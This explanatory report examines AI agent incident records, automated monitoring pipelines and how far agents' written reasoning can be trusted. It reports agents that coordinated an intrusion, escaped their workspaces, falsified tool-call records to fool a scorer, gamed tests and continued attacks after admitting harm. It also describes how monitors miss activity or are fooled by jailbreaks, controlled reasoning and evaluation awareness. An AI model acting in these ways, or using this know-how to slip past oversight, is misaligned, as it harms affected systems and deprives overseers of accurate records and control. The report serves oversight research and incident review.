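A complete transcript can contain a customer's correspondence, business secrets and passwords. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore suggests redaction, time limits on storage, or keeping only a summary of where information came from. Chan suggests reserving detailed records for high-stakes areas such as finance and law, or recording only that an agent used a certain tool. Each of these measures protects people but can hinder a later investigation, because nobody can tell in advance which details will matter.

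Shi and DiFranzo have a better answer to the question of who may read what. They would keep one source record and give each audience its own view of it. An auditor would see permissions and policy versions. A person whose booking an agent had cancelled would see that action, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to have it corrected. A shared action number would connect the views. This limits who can read the transcript, but somebody still has to store it.

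The investigators' own tools can also leak the material. Hugging Face's attack logs contained working credentials. The company first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own servers, so none of the credentials left the company.

How long the records last depends on the developer's terms. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it had detected a usage policy violation, and otherwise as the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Developers may have changed these terms since, so a reviewer has to check which terms applied at the time of the incident.

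A longer retention period for detected violations helps only if someone detects the violation before the ordinary period ends. Under a 30-day limit, by the time OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, it would have lost every record from before 20 June, including those covering the start of the first message board and the internet access in May. It could reconstruct those events because it still had its research records. A business customer in the same position might no longer have records from the relevant weeks.

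Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They also recommend storing logs for longer from the start when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases, and restricting which customers may choose zero retention. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it requires companies to predict where incidents will be serious. Two of the tasks that led OpenAI's agents to misuse Artifactory in May involved a spreadsheet and a protein file, and few people would have marked either task as high-risk.

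### Joint action across separate runs

Companies usually store one transcript per run, which makes it easy to miss what agents do together. On the evening of 11 July, according to OpenAI, an agent read four files in a public dataset. Taken alone, its transcript shows an agent reading public files. But the files held data from Hugging Face's production servers, where another agent had planted the program that uploaded them. Agents can also build on each other's work without being active at the same time. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

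In the July incident, METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. A search for the board's location then produced 1,196 transcripts. With the larger collection, METR could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, although in six cases it did not find the exact action. Searching for the place where agents communicated, as well as for suspicious acts, helps reviewers find the many participants who did nothing that looked like an intrusion.

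The records still lacked some activity. When an agent's workspace reset, recent entries disappeared from its transcript and its own memory, though its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. METR estimates that its records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services, and the copy of the board did not include those files.

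To join up such records, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging, deployers protect it, and whoever runs the software coordinating several agents keep the records coherent across agents and organisations. This can work for a planned team of agents, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so nobody was running coordinating software. Businesses will face the same difficulty if their agents start leaving notes for one another in a shared folder or ticket system. Chan and colleagues noted a related gap in 2024, when there was no method for determining that an agent had created another.

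### Altered entries

METR and OpenAI appear to disagree about whether the agents managed to falsify their records. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so they worked on ways to make the transcripts look better. METR found clear evidence of false tool calls in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed one word appears to have printed another. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

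The difference is probably not because OpenAI was unaware of the false entries. METR had already found them when it sent OpenAI a draft, a week before both reports came out on 26 August, and OpenAI commented on that draft.

The two statements could both be true if they refer to different logs. METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI does not specify which logs its graders and monitors read. METR established that agents edited some log files they could access, but that this did not affect the transcripts it received. However, METR guesses that a scorer would have used transcripts like its own. In this evaluation, no scoring model checked the transcripts and no chain-of-thought monitor was running, so OpenAI's assurance can hardly describe what such systems received at the time.

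More probably, OpenAI and METR mean different things by an affected log. The agents interfered with the system that carried out their commands, so that it ran something else or returned a false result. The transcript correctly recorded what the system returned. On this reading, OpenAI is right because nobody changed the log, and METR is also right because the entry gives a false picture of what happened on the machine. A reviewer who wants to know what the agent did should therefore give METR's finding more weight.

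The damage in July was small. All the false entries METR found were obvious tests, and it found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier entry. The agents had to prepare the deception through actions that remained visible in their transcripts, and they discussed it openly in their reasoning. METR warns that it may have missed subtler cases, and its automated search overlooked some that it later found by other means. When the agents reasoned about tampering, their target was the automated scorer, not people. A company that lets a program approve its agents' work by reading their logs could give them a similar reason to tamper.

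*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a partial defence. The agent writes its own account, while three separate recorders capture its tool traffic, its commands and its changes to files. After the session, another program compares these records and scores how well they agree. The recorders must be somewhere the agent cannot alter, which would have been difficult in July, when agents broke out of the workspaces meant to contain them. OpenAI could largely settle the disagreement by showing how one of METR's 96 cases appears in the log that its monitors read.

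## Automated monitors: how a flag is raised and what goes unflagged

In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time, according to company figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). No human team could read all their transcripts, so developers have automated monitors read them first.

### The stages of a monitoring pipeline

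*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how a typical developer monitors its own coding agents. An AI monitor reads the agents' activity, other software filters and summarises what the monitor flagged, and a small team examines a minority of the remaining cases. The team never sees a run that drops out at an earlier stage.

Suppose an expense agent sends a company file to a stranger. The run reaches the monitor only if the collection system identifies it as a run to cover, which may depend on the harness the agent uses. The monitor then reads the transcript and instructions on what to look for. OpenAI's monitors, for example, look for deception, cheating, data theft, attempts to get round safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour. The monitor scores how suspicious the run looks, and the system raises a flag if the score passes a threshold set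 by staff. Before a reviewer sees the case, another model may summarise the run, or drop the flag if it looks like a mistake.

Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more harmful runs but produces more false alarms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the monitor it uses during training on known ways of cheating at tasks, and the monitor reliably detected around 90% of them. Anthropic then let a model repeatedly revise the detected cheats while seeing the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of them fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard, since an agent would not normally get such feedback. Still, a detection rate measured on agents that make no effort to hide is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect agents that try to evade it.

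Developers also have to choose what the monitor reads. In an experiment that METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) describes, agents attempted a second task alongside an ordinary one, and another model had to notice. Accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. METR has also found that access to an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%, a result that Charnock and colleagues cite. (How far that reasoning reveals what an agent intends is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

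*How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that monitors often did better with part of the record than with every reasoning block and tool call. One remedy was to extract the relevant passages before judging them. In a test involving sabotaged code, this raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. The monitor in that test was GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, and stronger monitors may have less trouble with long transcripts.

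Good monitors are expensive to run, so developers often use a cheap monitor on most activity and keep the expensive one for whatever looks risky. When Anthropic did this with the classifiers that check its models' outputs for policy violations, the extra computing cost fell from 23% to about 1%, Srikumar and Nguyen report. However, the expensive monitor never checks anything that the cheap one wrongly passes.

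### Before the action or after it

Monitoring an agent after it acts can limit the consequences of an action but, unlike live monitoring, cannot prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal coding agents after the fact, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. OpenAI's review comes about 30 minutes after the session, by which time a colleague may already have approved the agent's code and merged it into the company's software.

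On 11 July, within 26 minutes of Hugging Face's server first releasing internal credentials, the agents had posted them on their message board for others to use. A monitor that read the run with a half-hour delay would have been too late to stop the credentials from spreading. It could still have been useful, because the agents had spent days preparing and continued the attack for two more days.

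In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's Codex, when an agent requests a tool call that needs elevated permissions, another model reviews the request before the harness carries it out. The reviewing model can block the call or ask the user to confirm it. Reviewing only these calls reduces cost and delay, but it misses any harm an agent can do with its ordinary permissions. For example, an expense agent that is already allowed to send email could send a file to the wrong person without triggering a review.

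Live monitoring is also difficult when permitted work resembles forbidden work. In its August 2026 incident report, quoted in *Six results from building agent containment*, UK AISI gave this as a reason for not yet monitoring its cybersecurity tests live. An agent in such a test is supposed to attack something, so the monitor has to distinguish allowed targets from forbidden ones. The problem is milder for customers' agents. If a company uses an agent to delete old records, a monitor can't treat deletion itself as suspicious and needs information about which records the company wanted to keep.

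### Single actions, whole runs and groups

Many harmful actions look harmless on their own. For example, it is not unusual for an agent to save a file in a package store, so a monitor that checks only that tool call would be right not to flag it. But the whole run might show that the agent was asking other agents to help it cheat. OpenAI's new monitors therefore examine sequences of activity.

A group of agents is harder still to monitor, because each transcript may contain only a small part of the plan. Comparing every pair of transcripts quickly becomes impractical. The roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, for example, would make about 720,000 pairs. A monitor for groups would probably have to start from something the agents share, such as an account, a folder or an outside address, and then read the runs that use it. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate,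 including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, but it has not published a detection rate for such coordination.

### What a small false-alarm rate costs

Three measures describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how rare harmful runs are.

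In an invented example, a company's agents complete a million runs a day, 10 of which are harmful. The monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 9 of the harmful runs, misses 1, and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its precision is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%. If a person needs ten minutes to review a flag, the day's flags take about 168 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people.

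| Version of the invented example | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| The monitor catches every harmful run | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 168 hours |
| The false-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 18 hours |
| A filter drops 95% of false flags and 20% of true ones | 7.2 | 50 | 12.6% | 9.5 hours |

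Cutting false alarms tenfold would reduce the reviewers' work by nearly 90%, while perfect detection would barely affect it. The filter in the last row makes the work manageable for two people. With that filter, only 72% of harmful runs would reach a person, but the company could still truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of them.

Anthropic's actual flag rate is close to the invented one. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them, according to company figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues. (Help Net Security reports roughly thirty summaries a week, which probably reflects an earlier period.) At ten minutes each, 50 reviews take about one working day, while reviewing every flag would take more than 400 full-time staff. OpenAI's figures imply that 10 to 100 in every million of its internal coding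 runs go on to further review.

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, treat these numbers as evidence that companies are handing the review of AI work to AI. They are right about the trend, but a low share of human review is not alarming by itself, because people should read very few runs if nearly all are harmless. Whether it is alarming depends on how many harmful runs are among the roughly 99,950 flags a week that no person at Anthropic reads, and the company has published very little about that.

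### What developers publish about detection

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) examines what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about monitoring their internal agents after the fact. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject. It concludes that the available information does not allow outsiders to assess how effective the monitoring is overall.

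Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are artificial transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic has reported that its monitor flags more than 80% of these, but it does not report how many pass the later filters and reach a person. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and that it sometimes changes the filters without measuring the effect on detection. A drop like the one from 90% to 72% in the invented example could therefore go unnoticed in practice.

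OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This result covers only cases that people had already noticed, so it doesn't show what share of all misconduct the monitor detects. If employees notice only blatant misconduct, a monitor could match them perfectly and still miss all subtle misconduct.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

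- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
- the share of those that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

Its fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, since the detection figures mean little otherwise. This may be the hardest recommendation to follow, because developers have few real attacks to copy. Unfortunately, the five recommendations don't include reporting the false-positive rate, which largely determines how low a company can practically set its threshold.

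GovAI studied documents, so it could identify missing evidence but could not say whether the monitors work. Somebody has to test them from inside to find that out.

### METR's tests at four companies

METR did some of this for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It was particularly concerned with "rogue deployments", agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises the work.

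METR compared models with and without written reasoning on four benchmarks, tested how misleading that reasoning could be, and collected information from four companies about their monitoring and the misleading reasoning they had observed. METR found that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors that read it were likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR's report documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and some of the agents had tried to cover their tracks. Some incidents came from public reports and METR's own tests, so the total does not measure how often such incidents occurred at the four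 companies.

The most direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of its monitoring while playing the role of a misbehaving model. The system did not cover agents that worked outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A bug also hid the work of subagents, which other agents start to do part of a task. Rein found a flaw in how the system identified the source of activity, which could leave some activity unmonitored. Simple jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to disregard its instructions) reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors' instructions warned of the attack. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) adds that some cloud jobs were not monitored at all.

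These are serious weaknesses, and Rein needed only modest effort to exploit them. But METR points out that the monitors did not have access to Rein's own notes and brainstorming, and would have caught him almost immediately if they had read them. Current models have to do most of their hard thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. It concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

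This is a reasonable argument, but it applies only where a monitor reads the agent's reasoning. No monitor was doing so in OpenAI's July evaluations, two months after METR published its report. METR's findings that agents reveal misbehavior in their reasoning and that monitoring coverage has gaps should therefore be considered together. The gaps at Anthropic came from ordinary engineering mistakes, which a developer can fix once it knows about them. METR's test apparently did not cover what happens after a flag is raised, so it does not show how many valid flags are lost at later stages.

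### OpenAI's monitors after July

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its newer Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. OpenAI aims to eventually extend it to all workloads that connect a model to tools.

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and a rule specifies when that person must pause the activity. The company is also adding sensors on the machines and tripwires that an intruder might set off. These are valuable because they do not depend on what an agent writes.

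To support the change, OpenAI ran its safeguards on records of the July incident. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tried or how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged. It makes a stronger claim about its current chain-of-thought monitors, which it says would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach.

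Both are hindsight tests, in which a developer runs a safeguard on an incident whose outcome it already knows. Such a test can show that the signs were in the record and that a monitor can recognise them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the monitor would catch the next incident. OpenAI acknowledges that, for its review of past runs, it improved the monitor's ability to find the types of behaviour seen in July "using the hindsight of our investigation". It has not explained how much of that improvement is in the deployed system. If the deployed system includes it, the monitor was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to find.

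OpenAI's claim is still probably true. The agents wrote about hacking in plain words for days, so detecting it would not have required a sophisticated monitor. But "more than a day" is vague, and OpenAI does not identify the action that would have triggered the page. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the breach. By the morning of 9 July, agents were running code in the workspace of one of Modal's customers. A page on the evening of 9 July would have been consistent with OpenAI's claim but too late for that customer.

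OpenAI also has not disclosed whether it was monitoring the training runs in which agents developed the first message board in May, though it was already monitoring the reasoning in many such runs. If it was monitoring them, either the monitors missed the board or someone received a flag and did not follow it up. If it wasn't, the gap in coverage extended beyond the July evaluations. Outsiders would learn more about the monitors from this answer than from a rerun of the July evaluations.

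No outside body has confirmed the hindsight results. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the planned fixes from its investigation, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. A more convincing test would freeze the monitor's settings, then try it on attacks designed by people who had not seen how it works. It would also run the monitor on an ordinary week's activity and count the false alarms, because a monitor that flagged everything would have passed the July test too.

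### Activity that no monitor reads

Monitoring can cover nearly all traffic and still miss the riskiest activity. OpenAI reports that its monitoring covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the July evaluations were not part of that traffic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that at labs with near-complete coverage, the unmonitored remainder tends to be in unusual or local set-ups. If those set-ups also have special access, 0.1% of the traffic could carry much more than 0.1% of the risk. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check whether monitors cover consequential activity, such as work on production systems or training infrastructure.

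Coverage can also weaken while the figure stays the same. Help Net Security, reporting on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, says that when a developer replaces a model, the new one behaves differently from its first day, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them. Staff may also remove rules that have never caught anything, which is dangerous if the behaviour is rare but does occur. The researchers worked from public descriptions, so they identified ways monitoring could decay but did not observe it decaying.

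An AI monitor may be a model similar to the agent it monitors, in which case the two could share blind spots and the monitor could miss the same errors as the agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also lists active collusion between them as a recognised risk. Using a monitor from a different developer might reduce both problems, but it would mean giving another company's model access to the transcripts.

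Most businesses that use agents have nothing like these pipelines. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that banks, hospitals and other firms lack the monitoring that regulators assume they have, and that these firms choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. Meanwhile, the share of agents' tools that can edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

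Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that firms monitor high-stakes agents closely and others lightly. An agent that checks loan applications needs more attention than one that summarises meetings. This is sound advice for a firm with a limited budget. They also point to network security, where companies keep a sample of traffic, such as one packet in every thousand. Sampling works less well for catching rare harm by agents. In the invented example, a company that examined one run in a thousand would find a harmful run about once every 100 days. It would find far more by running a cheap check on every run and reading the flagged ones closely.

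A smaller firm has fewer flags to review, but its monitor's precision is no better. With 1,000 runs a day and the same invented rates, the monitor would raise about one false alarm a day, which takes ten minutes to dismiss. A true flag would arrive about every 16 weeks, and the reviewer would have to recognise it after dismissing about 110 false ones.

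## How far an agent's written reasoning can be trusted

A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript will probably read the chain of thought first, because one sentence of it can explain what fifty tool calls leave unclear. OpenAI also built its new safeguards around monitors that read reasoning, and METR judged that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment, mainly because they have to think in writing. The evidence for relying on this text was fairly good at the end of 2025 but noticeably weaker a year later.

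### Why agents write their plans down

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. Hard tasks need more than that, so the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, as a person does with long division on paper. An agent that has to reconcile a year of expense claims, or plan a multi-stage break-in, writes its plan in the transcript because it needs to refer back to it.

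Training also gives a model no reason to keep a bad plan out of its written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its final answer, and OpenAI's policy is not to penalize it for what it writes on the way, so it learns to write whatever helps. The agent that wrote "We just need solve. Fine." before copying the software it was supposed to recreate had no incentive to soften its wording.

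In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposed monitoring models' written reasoning for safety, calling this a "new and fragile opportunity". The paper brought together researchers from competing laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with UK AISI and others. It asked developers to evaluate and report how well monitors could read their models' reasoning. The EU's code of practice has since made such reports part of what developers file with its AI Office, as *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out. The opportunity is fragile because a model may learn to do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning, and a change in training may teach it to leave things out.

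### Legible, faithful and complete reasoning

Written reasoning is legible if a reader can follow it. It is faithful if the reasons it gives produced the behaviour, and complete if it leaves out no reason that mattered. Suppose an expense agent changes the date on a receipt so that the claim meets a deadline. If it writes that it had misread the date, its reasoning is legible but unfaithful. If it writes only that the date was hard to read, which is true, its reasoning is incomplete.

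Nobody can check directly which reasons moved a model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's evaluation, argues that for most practical purposes nobody needs to. What counts is monitorability, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The expense agent's reasoning could be wrong about a great deal and still be monitorable, provided it mentions the deadline often enough for a monitor to suspect the date. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, since a stronger one may get more out of the same text. (UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for how well anyone can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.)

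The argument is convincing for a monitor used as an alarm, which only has to go off at the right moments. After an incident, a reviewer also needs to know the cause, because the remedy depends on it. A monitor can correctly report that an agent misbehaved while relying on an account that gets the cause wrong.

### OpenAI's measurements in 2025

OpenAI's evaluation, published in December 2025, consisted of 13 tests in 24 environments. In the intervention tests, researchers made a change, such as adding a hint to a question, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the model's reasoning that the change had affected the answer. The process tests used problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts had listed in advance, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used. In the outcome-property tests, the monitor had to predict a fact about the result that researchers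 could establish independently, such as whether a program cheated its own checks.

OpenAI scored the monitors with G-mean², which is the share of positive cases a monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, so lowering the threshold for flagging is not enough to get a good score.

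In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI judged most leading models fairly monitorable, though less so in some tests. For example, monitorability was very low in a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please its user.

Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A small model given plenty of time to reason could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, this approach used more computing and lost a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Reinforcement learning did not seem to make models harder to monitor. Across two large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, though OpenAI warned that much longer runs might turn out differently.

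OpenAI found that monitorability improved when it asked models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", after they had finished. Most of the gain came from the reasoning the models wrote before they replied, and the replies revealed less. A reviewer who questions an agent after an incident should therefore try to get the reasoning behind its answer. Many business customers cannot do this because they receive only a summary of the reasoning.

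### Less writing and more control over it

In another encouraging result from early 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models told to follow simple rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

The finding held for about six months. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating. According to Astra's system card (the developer's safety report), quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

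UK AISI found similar changes across developers, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The table takes its UK AISI results from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) and OpenAI's figures for control from a commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, which draws on the system card.

| Test | Earlier models | Later model |
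|---|---|---|
| Share of medium-length reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens, or word fragments) that the model controlled as instructed | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Hardest mathematics solved with no written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Undetected escapes from the weakest simulated sandbox, as a share of attempts carried out, when the monitor saw only actions | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

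The first of these results comes from models that were told to omit particular content from their reasoning, and UK AISI has no figures on how often models do this unprompted. Recent models followed the instruction better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI also warned in September that its mathematics estimate for Astra might be too high, because the model's training data could have included the problems.

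The sandbox result matters because reviewers rely on an agent's actions when its written reasoning is unhelpful. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the model refused to go ahead in 64% of runs. If the 45% rate of unnoticed escapes applies to all the remaining runs, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.

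OpenAI similarly saw no sign that Astra could hide difficult reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When researchers had the model solve an extra mathematics problem in secret, a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always detected it. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely confined to misconduct that requires little reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that an agent could work out the innocent parts of a plan in writing and never write down the purpose, just as a plotter whose notebook the police read could still use it for train times. The objection is sound, but the agent still has to act to carry out the plan, and the monitors OpenAI uses read actions as well as reasoning. They help less against sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, because a sandbagging model gives worse answers without taking any suspicious action. OpenAI concluded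 that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly.

UK AISI had expected something like this. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from developers, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. In Taylor's summary, much of today's oversight depends on properties that are likely to weaken unless somebody intervenes. They propose measuring the decline, working to preserve what still functions, and investing in other techniques as a fallback. Seven months later, the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of these properties were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

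OpenAI now expects the decline to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, its chief scientist, Pachocki, and colleagues (2026) report that better basic language prediction and some design changes help models reason without writing their reasoning down. They also report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. In OpenAI's earlier study, however, reinforcement learning cut one model's control more than tenfold. That was a small open-weight model trained on mathematics, so both results may be right, but the earlier one was a poor guide to the largest models.

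### What Claude said it believed

A model can also mislead a reviewer without leaving anything out. When Anthropic first diagnosed the Claude intrusions, it accepted Claude's repeated statements that the targets were simulated. It corrected that diagnosis in September 2026.

Anthropic changed its mind mostly because of a set of experiments on the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. So the model could recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

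Anthropic also edited what the model had just seen at points in the transcript and reran it from there. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to the attack raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the attack in about 45% of runs either way. If the belief that it was in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated host.

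In what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. This may come partly from momentum. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

The evidence suggests that Mythos 5's written beliefs were a poor guide to its conduct, but does not prove that it was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and tools that examine its internal activity gave only weak hints that its statements differed from its internal state. Still, it admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that its operators would not read the answer. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite an admitted risk, it took back the admission 56%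 of the time and stopped or cut back 7% of the time.

An agent's written reasoning can sway a monitor as well as a human reader. A monitor usually cannot inspect the network, so it has to judge from the transcript whether an action does real damage. If the agent repeatedly writes that nothing is real, the monitor may believe it. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions, did catch this behaviour.

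METR found that monitors have a higher catch rate on average when they read an agent's reasoning, so hiding it from them would be a mistake. A developer could instead run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and send the cases where they disagree to a person.

UK AISI reached similar conclusions about its own incident with Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Customers' agents will seldom be able to excuse their behaviour by calling a situation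 simulated, but an expense agent could use "the manager would surely approve this" in the same way. Reviewers should give that reasoning no more credit unless there is a record of the approval.

### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs of one UK AISI pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

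A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure, in which Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and counted only transcripts where awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how the awareness changed the behaviour, or even in which direction, which is what a reviewer would most want to know.

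A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts agents to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. But a tester whose tests were that obvious would have reported a 7% cheating rate for a model that cheated 34% of the time without the added line.

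A test predicts a model's behaviour in real use only if the model behaves much the same in both. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it believes somebody is grading it, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Mythos 5 had mistakenly written the same thing while it was on the real internet.

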